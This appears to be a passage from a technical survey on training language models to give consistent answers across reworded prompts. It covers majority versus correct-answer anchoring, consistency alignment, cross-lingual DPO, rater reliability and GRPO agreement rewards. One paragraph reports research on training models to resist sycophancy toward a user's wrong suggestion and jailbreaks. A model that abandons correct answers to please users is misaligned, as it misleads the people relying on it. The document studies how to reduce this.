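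An agreement score alone is not enough for preference training, because it doesn't specify which answer to make more likely under which wording. Developers can choose an *anchor answer* and train the model towards it under every wording in the group. The anchor can be the known correct answer or the model's own most frequent answer. Developers can also try ranking whole sets of answers without an anchor.

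### Anchoring on the correct answer

Suppose a model answers A to the first three wordings of a question, B to the fourth and C to the fifth, and the developer knows that A is correct. The developer can build one pair for each wording that got a wrong answer: A over B under the fourth wording and A over C under the fifth. Each is an ordinary preference pair with a single prompt, so DPO can use it unchanged. If B is correct, the pairs are B over A under each of the first three wordings and B over C under the fifth. If the correct answer is D, which the model never gave, the developer has to supply D as the preferred answer or leave the question out.

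These pairs are built without regard to agreement, which improves only as a by-product of accuracy. Partial gains in accuracy can make a model less consistent. For example, if a model answers A to all five wordings of a question whose correct answer is B, and training corrects its answer to only two of them, accuracy rises from 0 to 2/5 but pairwise agreement falls from 1 to 4/10.

The obvious limitation is that the developer needs an answer key. There is none for disputed questions, such as whether insects are conscious.

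### Anchoring on the most frequent answer

Majority anchoring doesn't require an answer key. The most frequent answer is A, so the pairs are A over B under the fourth wording and A over C under the fifth, regardless of which answer is correct.

| Correct answer | Pairs from a correct anchor | Pairs from a majority anchor | Accuracy if majority training succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A over B (wording 4), A over C (wording 5) | A over B (wording 4), A over C (wording 5) | 3/5 → 1 |
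| B | B over A (wordings 1, 2 and 3), B over C (wording 5) | A over B (wording 4), A over C (wording 5) | 1/5 → 0 |

When B is correct, majority anchoring trains the model to give up its only correct answer. Pairwise agreement still rises from 3/10 to 1, so the training would look completely successful if judged by consistency alone.

Majority anchoring can still make a model more accurate on average. Suppose the model answers A, A, A, B, C across five wordings of each of many questions, and training makes it answer A every time. Accuracy rises by 2/5 on questions where A is correct and falls by 1/5 on questions where B or C is. Average accuracy rises as long as A is correct more than half as often as B and C combined. But the share of these questions that the model gets right under at least one wording can only fall, because training removes every correct minority answer.

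Developers can try to keep only the trustworthy majorities. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024), which takes its votes from repeated answers to a single prompt, drops problems where the top answer gets fewer than half the votes. It also gives each pair a weight that depends on the votes and is zero when the chosen and rejected answers tie. Training worked less well when all pairs had the same weight. *Flip-Flop Consistency*, which votes across wordings, likewise requires a strict majority. Our example would pass both filters with three votes out of five, even if B is correct. (The Chain of Guidance method picks its anchor differently, by having a language model choose among the candidate answers.)

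The size of a majority may also be a poor guide to whether it is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studied small models on hard science problems, again with repeated answers to one prompt, and found that voting lowered expected accuracy on most of the problems. Neither the share of the most common answer nor the model's uncertainty about its words, measured on a few sample answers, helped predict which problems would benefit from a vote. Voting should be more reliable on questions that a model usually gets right.

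### Ranking whole sets of answers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, extend DPO to sets. They replace the implied reward of one answer with the average over a set:

loss = −log σ( β × mean over preferred set of log[p(y | x)/p₀(y | x)] − β × mean over rejected set of log[p(y | x)/p₀(y | x)] )

Researchers have tried to train properties that appear only across many answers, such as variety. In one experiment, they asked Llama 3 8B for random whole numbers and ranked evenly spread sets above uneven ones. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) trains for variety with ordinary preference pairs, preferring the most unusual of the good answers to the least unusual of the bad ones. A developer who wants agreement could reverse either rule, but both methods compare answers to the same prompt, not to rewordings of it.

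To use the set loss across rewordings, a developer would compute each answer's probability under its own wording. The following example is again derived from the formula, not from an experiment. Suppose the developer ranks the set A, A, A, A, A above A, A, A, B, C. The terms for the first three wordings are the same in both sets and cancel. The single loss then combines the two majority pairs, A against B under the fourth wording and A against C under the fifth. Ranking B, B, B, B, B above the mixed set would amount to anchoring on B.

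Developers might rather prefer any matching set over any mixed one, without choosing an anchor, but the set loss cannot represent this preference. With two wordings, the developer would rank the sets AA and BB above AB and BA, where AB means answer A under the first wording and B under the second. AA ranks above BA only if A has a higher implied reward than B under the first wording, and BB ranks above AB only if B has a higher implied reward than A under that same wording. If all four comparisons appear equally often, these requirements cancel out and the loss is lowest when the model does not change. The same contradiction arises in *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024), which sums a strength for each answer in a set instead of averaging the rewards.

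Drawing the sets from the model's own answers can make those answers less consistent. The model in the earlier example answers A with probability 0.8 under the first wording and 0.3 under the second, so its most common set is the mismatch AB. Ranking AA above AB pushes the second wording towards A, and ranking BB above AB pushes the first wording towards B. Either change alone would produce agreement, but both together produce the opposite mismatch, BA. On a fixed collection of such comparisons, perfect training with β = 4 brings both probabilities of A to 0.63, but with β = 0.1 the two wordings swap answers almost completely. Set ranking therefore seems to need an anchor too, at least in this form.

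Other researchers compare answers to different prompts. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts answers to related prompts and weights each contrast by how similar the prompts are. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), people choose between two instruction-response pairs with different instructions. A rater could then mark "January" under one wording as better than "July" under the other, which ordinary preference data cannot record. But the rater is still judging quality, and would record a tie whether both answers were "July" or both were "January".

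### Consistency alignment, step by step

The best-documented attempt to build preference pairs across rewordings is in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024). It used Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, each with an instruction and many example inputs with correct outputs. In one task, the input is a piece of dialogue with a marked number, and the task is to identify what the number refers to. In one such dialogue, a mother who has just taken away her daughter's phone for a month asks whether she should "make it two".

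First, a language model rewrites each task's instruction but leaves the input dialogue unchanged. Zhao and colleagues checked the rewritten instructions and found 93 to 95% of them accurate, depending on the model that wrote them.

They then fine-tune the model on the reworded instructions, each paired with the original input and correct output. For each of 700 training tasks, they combine ten instructions with ten inputs, making 70,000 examples in total. The comparison model gets ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same number of examples, with 100 different inputs per task and no reworded instructions.

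Next, the fine-tuned model answers each input once under each of the ten instructions. The same model scores these answers in two steps, judging whether each is of the expected type and whether it is correct. An answer of the wrong type scores 0, an incorrect answer of the right type scores 1, and a correct answer scores 2. In the dialogue task, "two" scores 0 because it repeats the number instead of naming what it counts. "Weeks" would score 1 and "months" 2.

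Each answer that scores 2 is paired, as the preferred answer, with every lower-scoring answer to the same input. Answers that score 1 are not paired with answers that score 0. For the answers A, A, A, B, C, this gives six pairs if A is correct and four if B is correct. If none of them is correct, the question yields no pairs.

The last step trains the model on these pairs with a ranking loss, summed over all pairs:

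ranking loss = max(0, log-probability of worse answer − log-probability of better answer)

This loss is positive while the model gives the worse answer a higher probability, and zero once the better answer is ahead by any margin. Unlike DPO's, its formula does not include the starting model. Zhao and colleagues do not specify which prompt wording they use to compute each probability. If they score each answer under the wording that produced it, the loss compares probabilities across prompts. If they score both under one wording, the pair is an ordinary preference pair.

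The training loss is the ranking loss plus λ times an imitation loss, which is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss computed on the highest-scoring answer. The weight λ is normally 1.

#### What the score rewards

Zhao and colleagues call the scores "self-rewards" because the model itself produces them, not human raters or a separate reward model. But the scoring prompt includes the dataset's reference answer along with the question and the answer to be judged, so the method is a case of correct-answer anchoring. Training never compares the answers to different wordings with each other. The model learns to answer correctly under every wording, so its answers agree where only one answer counts as correct.

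On open-ended tasks, answers can score equally well without agreeing. When the task is to write a title, for example, the scoring prompt also accepts any answer that is fluent and plausible for the question. A model could write five quite different titles for five wordings and score 2 each time, and the method would form no pairs from them. That is probably right for titles, but it makes "consistency alignment" a somewhat misleading name.

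### What each stage achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 56 tasks that were not in the training data. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of each task's instruction, and each model answered ten inputs under every version. The consistency rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same input that GPT-4 judged to agree.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on reworded instructions | With ranking stage |
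|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.649 | 0.709 | 0.775 | 0.830 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.827 | 0.839 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.574 | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.811 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.759 | 0.810 |

Consistency rose at every stage for all four models, with an average total gain of 13.9 percentage points. More than half of that gain, 7.5 points, came from ordinary fine-tuning, which did not involve rewordings. The reworded instructions added 3.0 points, and the ranking stage, which used the preference pairs, added 3.4, about a quarter of the total.

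The ranking stage improved Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 13B by more than 5 points each, but Vicuna-13B by only 1.2 and Llama 2 7B by 1.9. With 560 groups of answers from 56 tasks and no repeated training runs, the smaller gains could be due to chance. Some of the gain may also come from the extra training rather than the ranking, since this stage runs through the same tasks three more times and includes the imitation loss. A fairer comparison would have given the model from before this stage the same amount of extra fine-tuning.

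The answers also improved in quality, as expected from a method that rewards correctness. Zhao and colleagues measured this with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that an answer shares with the reference. The ranking stage raised one version of this score, ROUGE-L, by 0.7 to 3.4 points for all four models. Word overlap is a crude measure, but a small human evaluation also found an improvement. For Vicuna-13B, the ranking stage changed 27% of the answers. The researchers themselves graded 100 of the changed answers and found 31 better than before, 9 worse and 60 equally good. If that sample is typical, the net improvement was about 6% of all Vicuna-13B answers.

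Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023. Vicuna-13B narrowly overtook the GPT-4 of the time, then among the strongest models available (0.839 against 0.830). The weakest models had the most room to improve, with Llama 2 7B starting at 0.574, so the gains are limited evidence of how much the same method would improve a current model.

#### Ablations

Zhao and colleagues ran ablations on Vicuna-13B, removing or changing one part of their method at a time to see how much it mattered. They reported nearly all the results only as ROUGE scores, so the effects of the scorer and the loss on consistency are unknown.

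The results of the ranking stage depend heavily on the scorer. With the fine-tuned model as scorer, ROUGE-L rose from 0.401 to 0.419. With the original Vicuna-13B as scorer, it fell to 0.388, slightly below the 0.390 of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the scorer was given the reference answer. Developers who have no reference answers would presumably need an even better scorer.

Scoring only for correctness, without the check on the answer type, lowered ROUGE-L from 0.419 to 0.405. Zhao and colleagues think the type check helps because it is an easier judgement for the model.

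Removing the imitation loss (λ = 0) gave lower scores than a weight of 0.5 or 1. A weight of 10 also lowered them, because imitation then outweighed the ranking. The drop at 10 is the paper's best evidence that the pairs contribute something that imitating good answers does not.

They also varied the number of instructions per task during fine-tuning while keeping the total number of examples fixed. Both consistency and ROUGE improved from one instruction to ten and declined with twenty or thirty, because each additional wording reduced the number of different inputs.

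### Pairs across languages

Little later work builds on this. No DPO study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made its preference pairs only from rewordings in one language. The closest experiments use translations, which are rewordings of a sort, or prompts with added text.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) apply majority anchoring across languages in *CALM*. They ask a model a multiple-choice question in several languages, sample several reasoned answers in each, and take the most frequent choice as the anchor. They use each answer that disagrees with the anchor as the rejected half of a pair. For the preferred half, they translate a majority answer into the rejected answer's language, so that both halves fit the same prompt. They then train the model on these pairs with standard DPO.

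On commonsense questions in six languages, preference training on majority and rejected answers raised Llama 3 8B's consistency from 57.7% to 61.1% and its average accuracy from 58.8% to 62.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same majority answers reached 59.7% consistency and 60.0% accuracy. The rejected answers therefore seem to have helped, although the difference in consistency is only 1.4 points.

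More surprisingly, the majority pairs worked about as well as correct ones. When CALM kept only the pairs whose preferred answer was correct, Llama 3's accuracy was no higher in any of the languages compared, and it was 3.3 points lower in Chinese on the commonsense questions. For Mistral 7B, the correct pairs worked better in English but worse in Chinese and French.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*. They compared the two kinds of pairs and their own method, direct consistency optimization (DCO), on general-knowledge questions in twelve languages. Their consistency score, out of 100, compares how a model ranks all the answer options in different languages. Each cell below gives the change in consistency, then the change in accuracy outside English, both in points.

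| Model | Consistency before | Correct-answer pairs | Majority pairs | DCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 | +12.3 / +13.9 | +4.2 / +4.1 | +10.6 / +9.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 | +6.5 / +3.4 | +3.0 / 0.0 | +6.5 / +2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | +3.0 / +4.2 | +0.3 / −1.1 | +2.7 / +1.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72.2 | +1.3 / +2.5 | +1.4 / −2.1 | +5.3 / +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | +10.1 / +8.8 | +3.0 / −5.0 | +9.4 / +7.6 |

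Training on majority pairs made every model more consistent, but three of the five became less accurate outside English. Llama 3.1 gained 3 points in consistency and lost 5 in accuracy, much as in the example where B is correct. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to languages in which the models mostly guess, because those guesses distort the majority vote. That may be part of the reason, but they had already excluded the two worst of these languages, Swahili and Yoruba, from this experiment.

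The two papers probably disagree because they used the answer key differently. In their correct-pairs version, the CALM researchers used it to drop questions whose majority answer was wrong, so the model learned nothing from those questions. Liu and colleagues built a pair for every question, with the correct answer as the preferred one, so the model also learned from questions where its majority answer was wrong. An answer key appears to help much more when it supplies the preferred answer than when it only filters out questions.

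DCO needs no answer key or vote. It trains the model towards a target that multiplies each answer's probability under one prompt by its probability under the translated prompt, then rescales the products to sum to 1. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, multiplying the two odds of A gives 12 to 7, so with equal weights the target probability of A is 0.63 under both prompts. The model's most probable answer is then the same for both prompts, but answers sampled under each would still differ 47% of the time.

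Multiplying probabilities gives an answer more weight when the model is more confident in it, whereas a vote counts all answers equally. This helps if the model is usually less confident in its wrong answers, as Qwen2.5-14B was. Its average entropy over the answer options was 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest also using DCO on paraphrased prompts, but did not test this. The gains might be smaller than across languages, because a model often has trouble retrieving in one language what it can retrieve in another, and this gap should be smaller between two English wordings.

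### Pairs from prompts with added text

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) use the model's answer to a version of the prompt that the developers trust as the anchor. They took multiple-choice questions and added a remark in which the user favours a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?". The model's answer without the remark is the preferred answer, and its answer with the remark is the rejected one. Both are paired with the prompt that contains the remark. This method needs neither an answer key nor a vote, but it assumes that the model answers the plain prompt well.

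DPO on these pairs greatly improved the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, which avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 48.9% of questions before training and 72.0% afterwards. Three larger Gemma models improved by only 1.5 to 4.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model tested, fell from 86.0% to 73.0%, although its accuracy on plain questions hardly changed.

Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone did better on every model except the smallest, and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash to 89.2%. Irpan and colleagues do not explain why training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers hurt Gemini's performance. An added opinion also differs from a rewording because it gives the model a reason, though a bad one, to change its answer. Still, the result comes from the most recent and strongest model on which anyone has compared such pairs with supervised fine-tuning.

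## Why are such preferences hard to collect?

The experiments described so far took their preference pairs from answer keys, majority votes or the models' own answers. Developers could instead ask people which behaviour they prefer across rewordings of a prompt. This would be most useful where there is neither an answer key nor a trustworthy majority vote, but it demands much more of raters than choosing between two answers to one prompt.

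### Three kinds of judgement

A rater shown a paraphrase group can judge whether two prompts mean the same thing, whether two answers do, or which of two sets of answers is better.

People seem to be good at judging which answers match, since the volunteers who did this for Raj and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.9. But two raters can agree on which answers match and still disagree about which set is better, because ranking sets also requires deciding how much consistency matters. Suppose a model is asked five times in which month the Earth is closest to the Sun. One set of answers says January four times and July once, and another says July five times. A rater who knows the correct month will probably choose the mixed set, but one who doesn't may prefer the all-July set because it looks more reliable.

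Knowing the subject may not help raters choose between sets of answers to a disputed question. Asked in five different wordings whether insects are conscious, a model might say yes every time in one set, but in another say yes three times and twice say that nobody knows. Raters could reasonably prefer the uniform set for its predictability or the mixed set for its candour. Nobody seems to have measured how well raters would agree on such choices.

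Raters also sometimes have to judge the prompts before they can judge the answers. "At what point is the Earth nearest to the Sun?" can refer to a date or a place in the orbit, so "early January" and "at perihelion", the name of the nearest point, are both correct answers. A rater who saw only the answers would probably mark them as different, although the model had made no mistake.

### The number of comparisons

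With one answer for each of n wordings, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers to compare, so ten wordings give 45 pairs. Comparing every pair in 1,000 groups of ten wordings takes 45,000 judgements. At an illustrative price of 50 cents each, these would cost $22,500, while 1,000 ordinary preference pairs would cost $500. If the model answers each wording five times, to separate the effect of wording from chance, each group has 1,125 pairs of answers to different wordings.

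Raters can save work by sorting the answers into piles and comparing each new answer with one member of each pile. This takes nine comparisons if all ten answers match, and at most 17 if they fall into two piles. But this method assumes that two answers match each other if they both match a third. "In January" could match both "in early January" and "in late January", which contradict each other, so the piles may depend on the order in which the rater reads the answers.

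Ranking two sets takes only one judgement, but the rater has to read up to 20 answers to make it, and the ranking doesn't show which answers influenced the judgement. There are also far too many possible sets to compare, since five candidate answers for each of ten wordings can be combined into almost ten million sets.

### How stable are raters' judgements?

People do not always make the same choice when they compare the same answers again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgements that one answer was only slightly better were so unstable that the researchers left them out when testing their models. A preference for four matching answers over three might often be this slight.

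Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings don't reflect a settled preference. They draw on decades of survey research, which found that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They looked for signs of this in two existing datasets. In PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100 with a slider. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

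Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. The median PRISM rater's scores differed by that much on 56% of the similar pairs they had scored, and the median PluriHarms rater's on 37%. Most of these differences probably have causes other than wording.

The researchers looked for similar prompts using a small embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers). They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and set the threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. Texts on the same subject in similar words score high even if their writers want different things.

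The PRISM figure is almost no evidence about the effect of wording, because the paired prompts hardly differed. Of the 136 pairs whose scores differed by 15 points or more, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. PRISM participants scored up to four models' answers to their opening prompt side by side, and they had good reason to score a good answer and a bad one differently. The share of pairs with large score gaps stayed at 54 to 55% when Ghafouri and colleagues varied the similarity threshold from 0.6 to 1.

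It does include some very unstable scores, such as one person's 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model, but they selected these cases for their large gaps, so we can't tell from them how common such gaps are. Kirk and colleagues had done their own check of 44 cases in which a participant received identical answers, without selecting by score. The median gap was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. Those answers usually appeared side by side, which makes it easier to score them alike.

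The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered only three of them equivalent. In one of the other four, the first prompt asks how a school records grades and the second asks what personal details it records, so a rater can find the second more harmful without being inconsistent.

The best figure in the paper for the effect of wording comes from the three equivalent pairs, on which 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for a pair of harmless questions about executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, and about 23% for the other two pairs, which concern hacking and the safety systems of a nuclear reactor. One rater gave the reactor request 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. However, one researcher alone decided which pairs were equivalent. Also, no rater saw the same wording twice, so some of these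 gaps might have appeared without any change of wording.

The form of the question also matters. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate an early open model's answers individually from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose the better of two answers or call them equal. Across 500 comparisons, the ratings and direct choices disagreed 59% of the time. In most of these cases, one method produced a tie and the other a preference. The two methods favored opposite answers in 14% of all comparisons, or about a third of those in which both gave a clear preference. Some of these reversals probably reflect ordinary disagreement between people, since a fourth rater's choices agreed with those of three others only 63% of the time.

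Whether people rated or compared answers also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI rater's ratings and another on its choices between answers, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picks with a reference model's answers, the picks based on choices won 45% of the time and those based on ratings won 39%. When people rated the answers one at a time, the two did about equally well. Developers collecting preferences over sets of answers would also have to choose a method, and might get different preferences from raters who score each set than from raters who compare two sets.

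### When do two prompts call for the same answer?

People rarely supply rewordings unless asked. Kirk and colleagues found 154 groups of near-identical prompts among the about 8,000 opening prompts in PRISM. The five largest groups varied only in capitalisation and punctuation, and three of them were greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated or reworded items their analysis needed. They estimate that a skilled writer could produce 1,000 equivalent pairs in two to four hours, but that is 7 to 14 seconds per pair, which seems far too little for careful work.

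Developers therefore mostly have language models write the rewordings. These usually keep the original meaning, and 93 to 95% of Zhao and colleagues' rewritten instructions were accurate. Even at that rate, a group of ten would contain at least one bad rewording 40 to 52% of the time if errors were independent. Each bad rewording affects nine of the 45 pairs in its group, and preferring agreement in those pairs would train the model to ignore a real difference in meaning.

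Some of these errors are easy to miss. For example, *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of sensitivity to prompts, notes that deleting a word such as "of" or "to" can make a quantity ambiguous. For that test, people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored how well each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The human raters agreed well with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.78, which counts near misses as partial agreement), and GPT-4o's verdicts matched theirs 94% of the time. But the rank correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.45. The 94% is weak evidence that GPT-4o would catch the few bad paraphrases, because when nearly all paraphrases are good, a judge can agree with people most of the time by approving nearly everything.

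Other prompts are ambiguous from the start. The two questions about *The Simpsons* mentioned earlier come from AmbigQA, a dataset that pairs ambiguous questions with clarified versions and an answer to each. A rater might accept either clarified question as a rewording of the original, "When did *The Simpsons* first air on television?", although the two have different answers. A developer who checks each rewording only against the original could put both in one group and reward the model for giving them the same date.

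Whether two prompts are equivalent also depends on what people are judging. One prompt in the Goldman Sachs pair is about which degrees are most common among senior executives, and the other is about where the chief executive went to college. They are equivalent in harm, which is all that PluriHarms measures, but they need different answers.

Even when two prompts ask for the same fact, their wording can reveal something about who is asking. A child and an astronomer might both ask when the Earth is closest to the Sun, and the astronomer's phrasing may justify a more technical answer. The user's stated purpose can matter more. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find a question about dangerous household items less harmful when the user says they want to avoid the risks, and a model might well answer the two versions differently.

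Raters need to know which part of the answer should stay the same when a prompt is reworded. For the question about the Earth's orbit, the date should stay the same, but the length and tone may vary. For advice, the recommendation should probably stay the same unless the new wording changes the facts of the case or the user's goals. Raters told only to prefer similar answers would penalise useful adaptation as well as inconsistency.

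### AI raters

The obvious advantage of AI raters is their price. In 2023 Bansal and colleagues paid $600 for 46,500 comparisons by GPT-3.5 Turbo, each made in both orders, or about 1.3 cents per comparison. At that rate, the 45,000 answer pairs in 1,000 groups of ten would cost about $580. The model's choices agreed with the majority of three people 60.5% of the time, almost as often as a fourth person's did. (Chain of Guidance needs several calls to a language model per question.)

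But AI raters share the fault that they would help to correct. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, whose finding that AI judges change their verdicts with the wording of their instructions came up earlier, also includes a comparison with people. Ten experienced freelancers rated 650 items under the same five versions of the instructions, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.80. Two earlier studies that the researchers cite put the loss from rewording at only about 0.1 for human raters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a much larger loss for AI judges, from 0.89 when they repeated the task with unchanged instructions to an average of 0.40 across the five versions. (The paper's text gives an even lower figure, 0.24.)

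The loss was smallest when the judges had something definite to check. Agreement averaged 0.69 on whether a given text supported an answer, but 0.26 on the general quality of a reply in a conversation. AI raters are therefore probably better suited to matching answers than to ranking whole sets. The similarity between two versions of the instructions, measured with an embedding model, did not predict how well the verdicts agreed (r = −0.11).

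The type of rewording may matter more. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several rewordings of the instructions for an AI annotator. Rearranging the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions. Replacing words with synonyms moved them by 3 points from the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

One remedy is to run the AI judge under several wordings of its instructions and combine the verdicts. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, the most successful rule kept a verdict only if more than half of the five wordings produced it. The results correlated with human scores at 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55 on three datasets, compared with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 for a simple average of the five scores.

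Much of this gain seems to come from leaving out hard items. On tasks with more than two possible scores, only 59% of items reached a majority. When the researchers kept the other items and used their average scores, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, better than the simple average on one dataset and worse on the other two. They did not compare their method with asking the same question several times in the same words, so repetition alone might explain part of the benefit.

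Voting across wordings cannot remove a mistake that the judge makes under every wording. Such mistakes are a particular risk when the model in training judges its own answers, as in consistency alignment. If it has wrongly learned that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July, it may well give high scores to five answers that repeat the error.

### Repeated ranking

Developers can drop unstable judgements instead of averaging them. Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, collected answers from seven language models to 2,714 prompts in 62 languages and had GPT-4 rank each set of seven answers five times, changing only their order each time. Only 8.4% of the top answers came top all five times, and 20.2% of the bottom answers came last every time.

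Devine measured how well the five rankings of each set of answers agreed, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst answers, using either all the prompts or only those with the most stable rankings. Training on the half with the most stable rankings gave results as good as or better than training on the full dataset in five of the six languages tested. Training on half as many prompts also takes less compute, although GPT-4 first had to rank every set five times.

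A stable ranking can still be biased. GPT-4 ranked its own answers highest on average, well ahead of the next model's. Its answers may have been the best, since it was the strongest of the seven models, but repeating the ranking could not show whether GPT-4 was biased towards its own style. The final test used GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, as the judge, so a shared bias could have made the trained model look better than it was.

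Devine's filter also removes the prompts whose answers are hardest to rank. This suits ordinary preference training, because a model learns little from nearly equal answers. But ordinary training improves consistency least when raters are evenly divided, so the filter may discard the questions most valuable for teaching consistency. A developer could instead repeat the ranking under different wordings of the prompt and keep only the rankings that stay the same. This would remove preferences that depend on wording, which changing the order of the answers does not do.

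### Weighting raters by reliability

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, give more weight to raters who seem reliable. Their method assumes that each comparison has one true verdict (A is better, B is better, or a tie) that nobody observes directly. It starts with a guess at the true verdicts and uses it to estimate how often each rater gives each verdict when A, B or a tie is correct. It then uses these estimates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. A rater's reliability is the average rate at which they give the correct verdict.

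The method drops comparisons that it classes as ties and trains on the rest with a weighted version of the DPO loss. The weight depends on how strongly the reliable raters agree:

weight = ½ [tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1]

Here H is the entropy of the votes for A and B, after weighting each vote by the rater's reliability, and λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. With five equally reliable raters and λ = 1, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51, so the divided vote still counts more than half as much as the unanimous one.

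Huang and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with several human judgements per comparison. With DPO and the smaller dataset, it raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate on one chat benchmark from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its win rate on another from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5 7B's win rate rose by about one point on the first benchmark and fell by about one on the second. When the researchers kept the weights but replaced the estimated verdicts with a simple vote, Llama did about as well as with ordinary DPO, or slightly worse, so most of the benefit seems to come from better verdicts and from dropping ties. The method classed 29% of comparisons as ties in one dataset and 32% in the other, compared with about 12% under simple voting.

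None of these tests used reworded prompts, so they do not show whether the method makes a model more consistent. The method also needs several raters for each comparison, which would multiply the number of judgments needed for a paraphrase group. It estimates a rater's reliability from agreement with other raters, so it cannot correct an error that most of them share. If four raters believe that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July and a fifth knows that it is closest in January, the method will probably treat the fifth as unreliable.

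Selecting raters for consistency can also change the values that the data reflect. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's scores varied within a topic, relative to their usual spread. The steadier half of the raters scored content as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. In simulated panels of five, using only the steadier raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. Steadier raters are not necessarily more accurate, and a developer who relied on them might unintentionally make a model stricter.

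## Can reinforcement learning reward agreement directly?

Human judgements are expensive and often unstable, but a program can quickly check whether two short answers match, and reinforcement learning can use that check as a reward. Reinforcement learning also scores the model's current answers rather than a fixed set of preference pairs, which changes what happens when no anchor answer is chosen.

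### How GRPO learns from scores

Most of the work on agreement rewards uses *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train models in mathematics. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a program or reward model gives each answer a reward. GRPO then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

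Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. Suppose the model answers the question about the Earth's orbit four times, twice with January and twice with July. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The rewards have an average and a standard deviation of 1/2, so each January answer has an advantage of +1 and each July answer has an advantage of −1. If only one of the four answers is January, it has an advantage of 1.73 and each July answer has −0.58, so training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rare.

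GRPO limits how far a single update can move the model. Developers can also add the penalty RLHF uses for moving away from the starting model, again weighted by β.

If all four answers receive the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (Developers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the group, whether the answers are all correct or all wrong.

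Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. Two answers with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 get advantages of −1 and +1, as if the rewards had been 0 and 1.

### The agreement reward

An answer's *agreement reward* is its average similarity to the model's answers to the other wordings in the paraphrase group. With exact matching, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are not. Suppose a question has three wordings and the model answers each of them twice:

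| Wording | Answers | Agreement rewards | Advantages, separate group for each wording | Advantages, one pooled group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 | −0.71, −0.71 |
| 2 | A, B | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 | +1.41, +1.41 |
| 3 | B, B | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 | −0.71, −0.71 |

Each answer A to wording 1 matches one of the four answers to the other wordings, so its reward is 1/4. Each answer to wording 2 matches two of the four answers to the other wordings, so its reward is 1/2.

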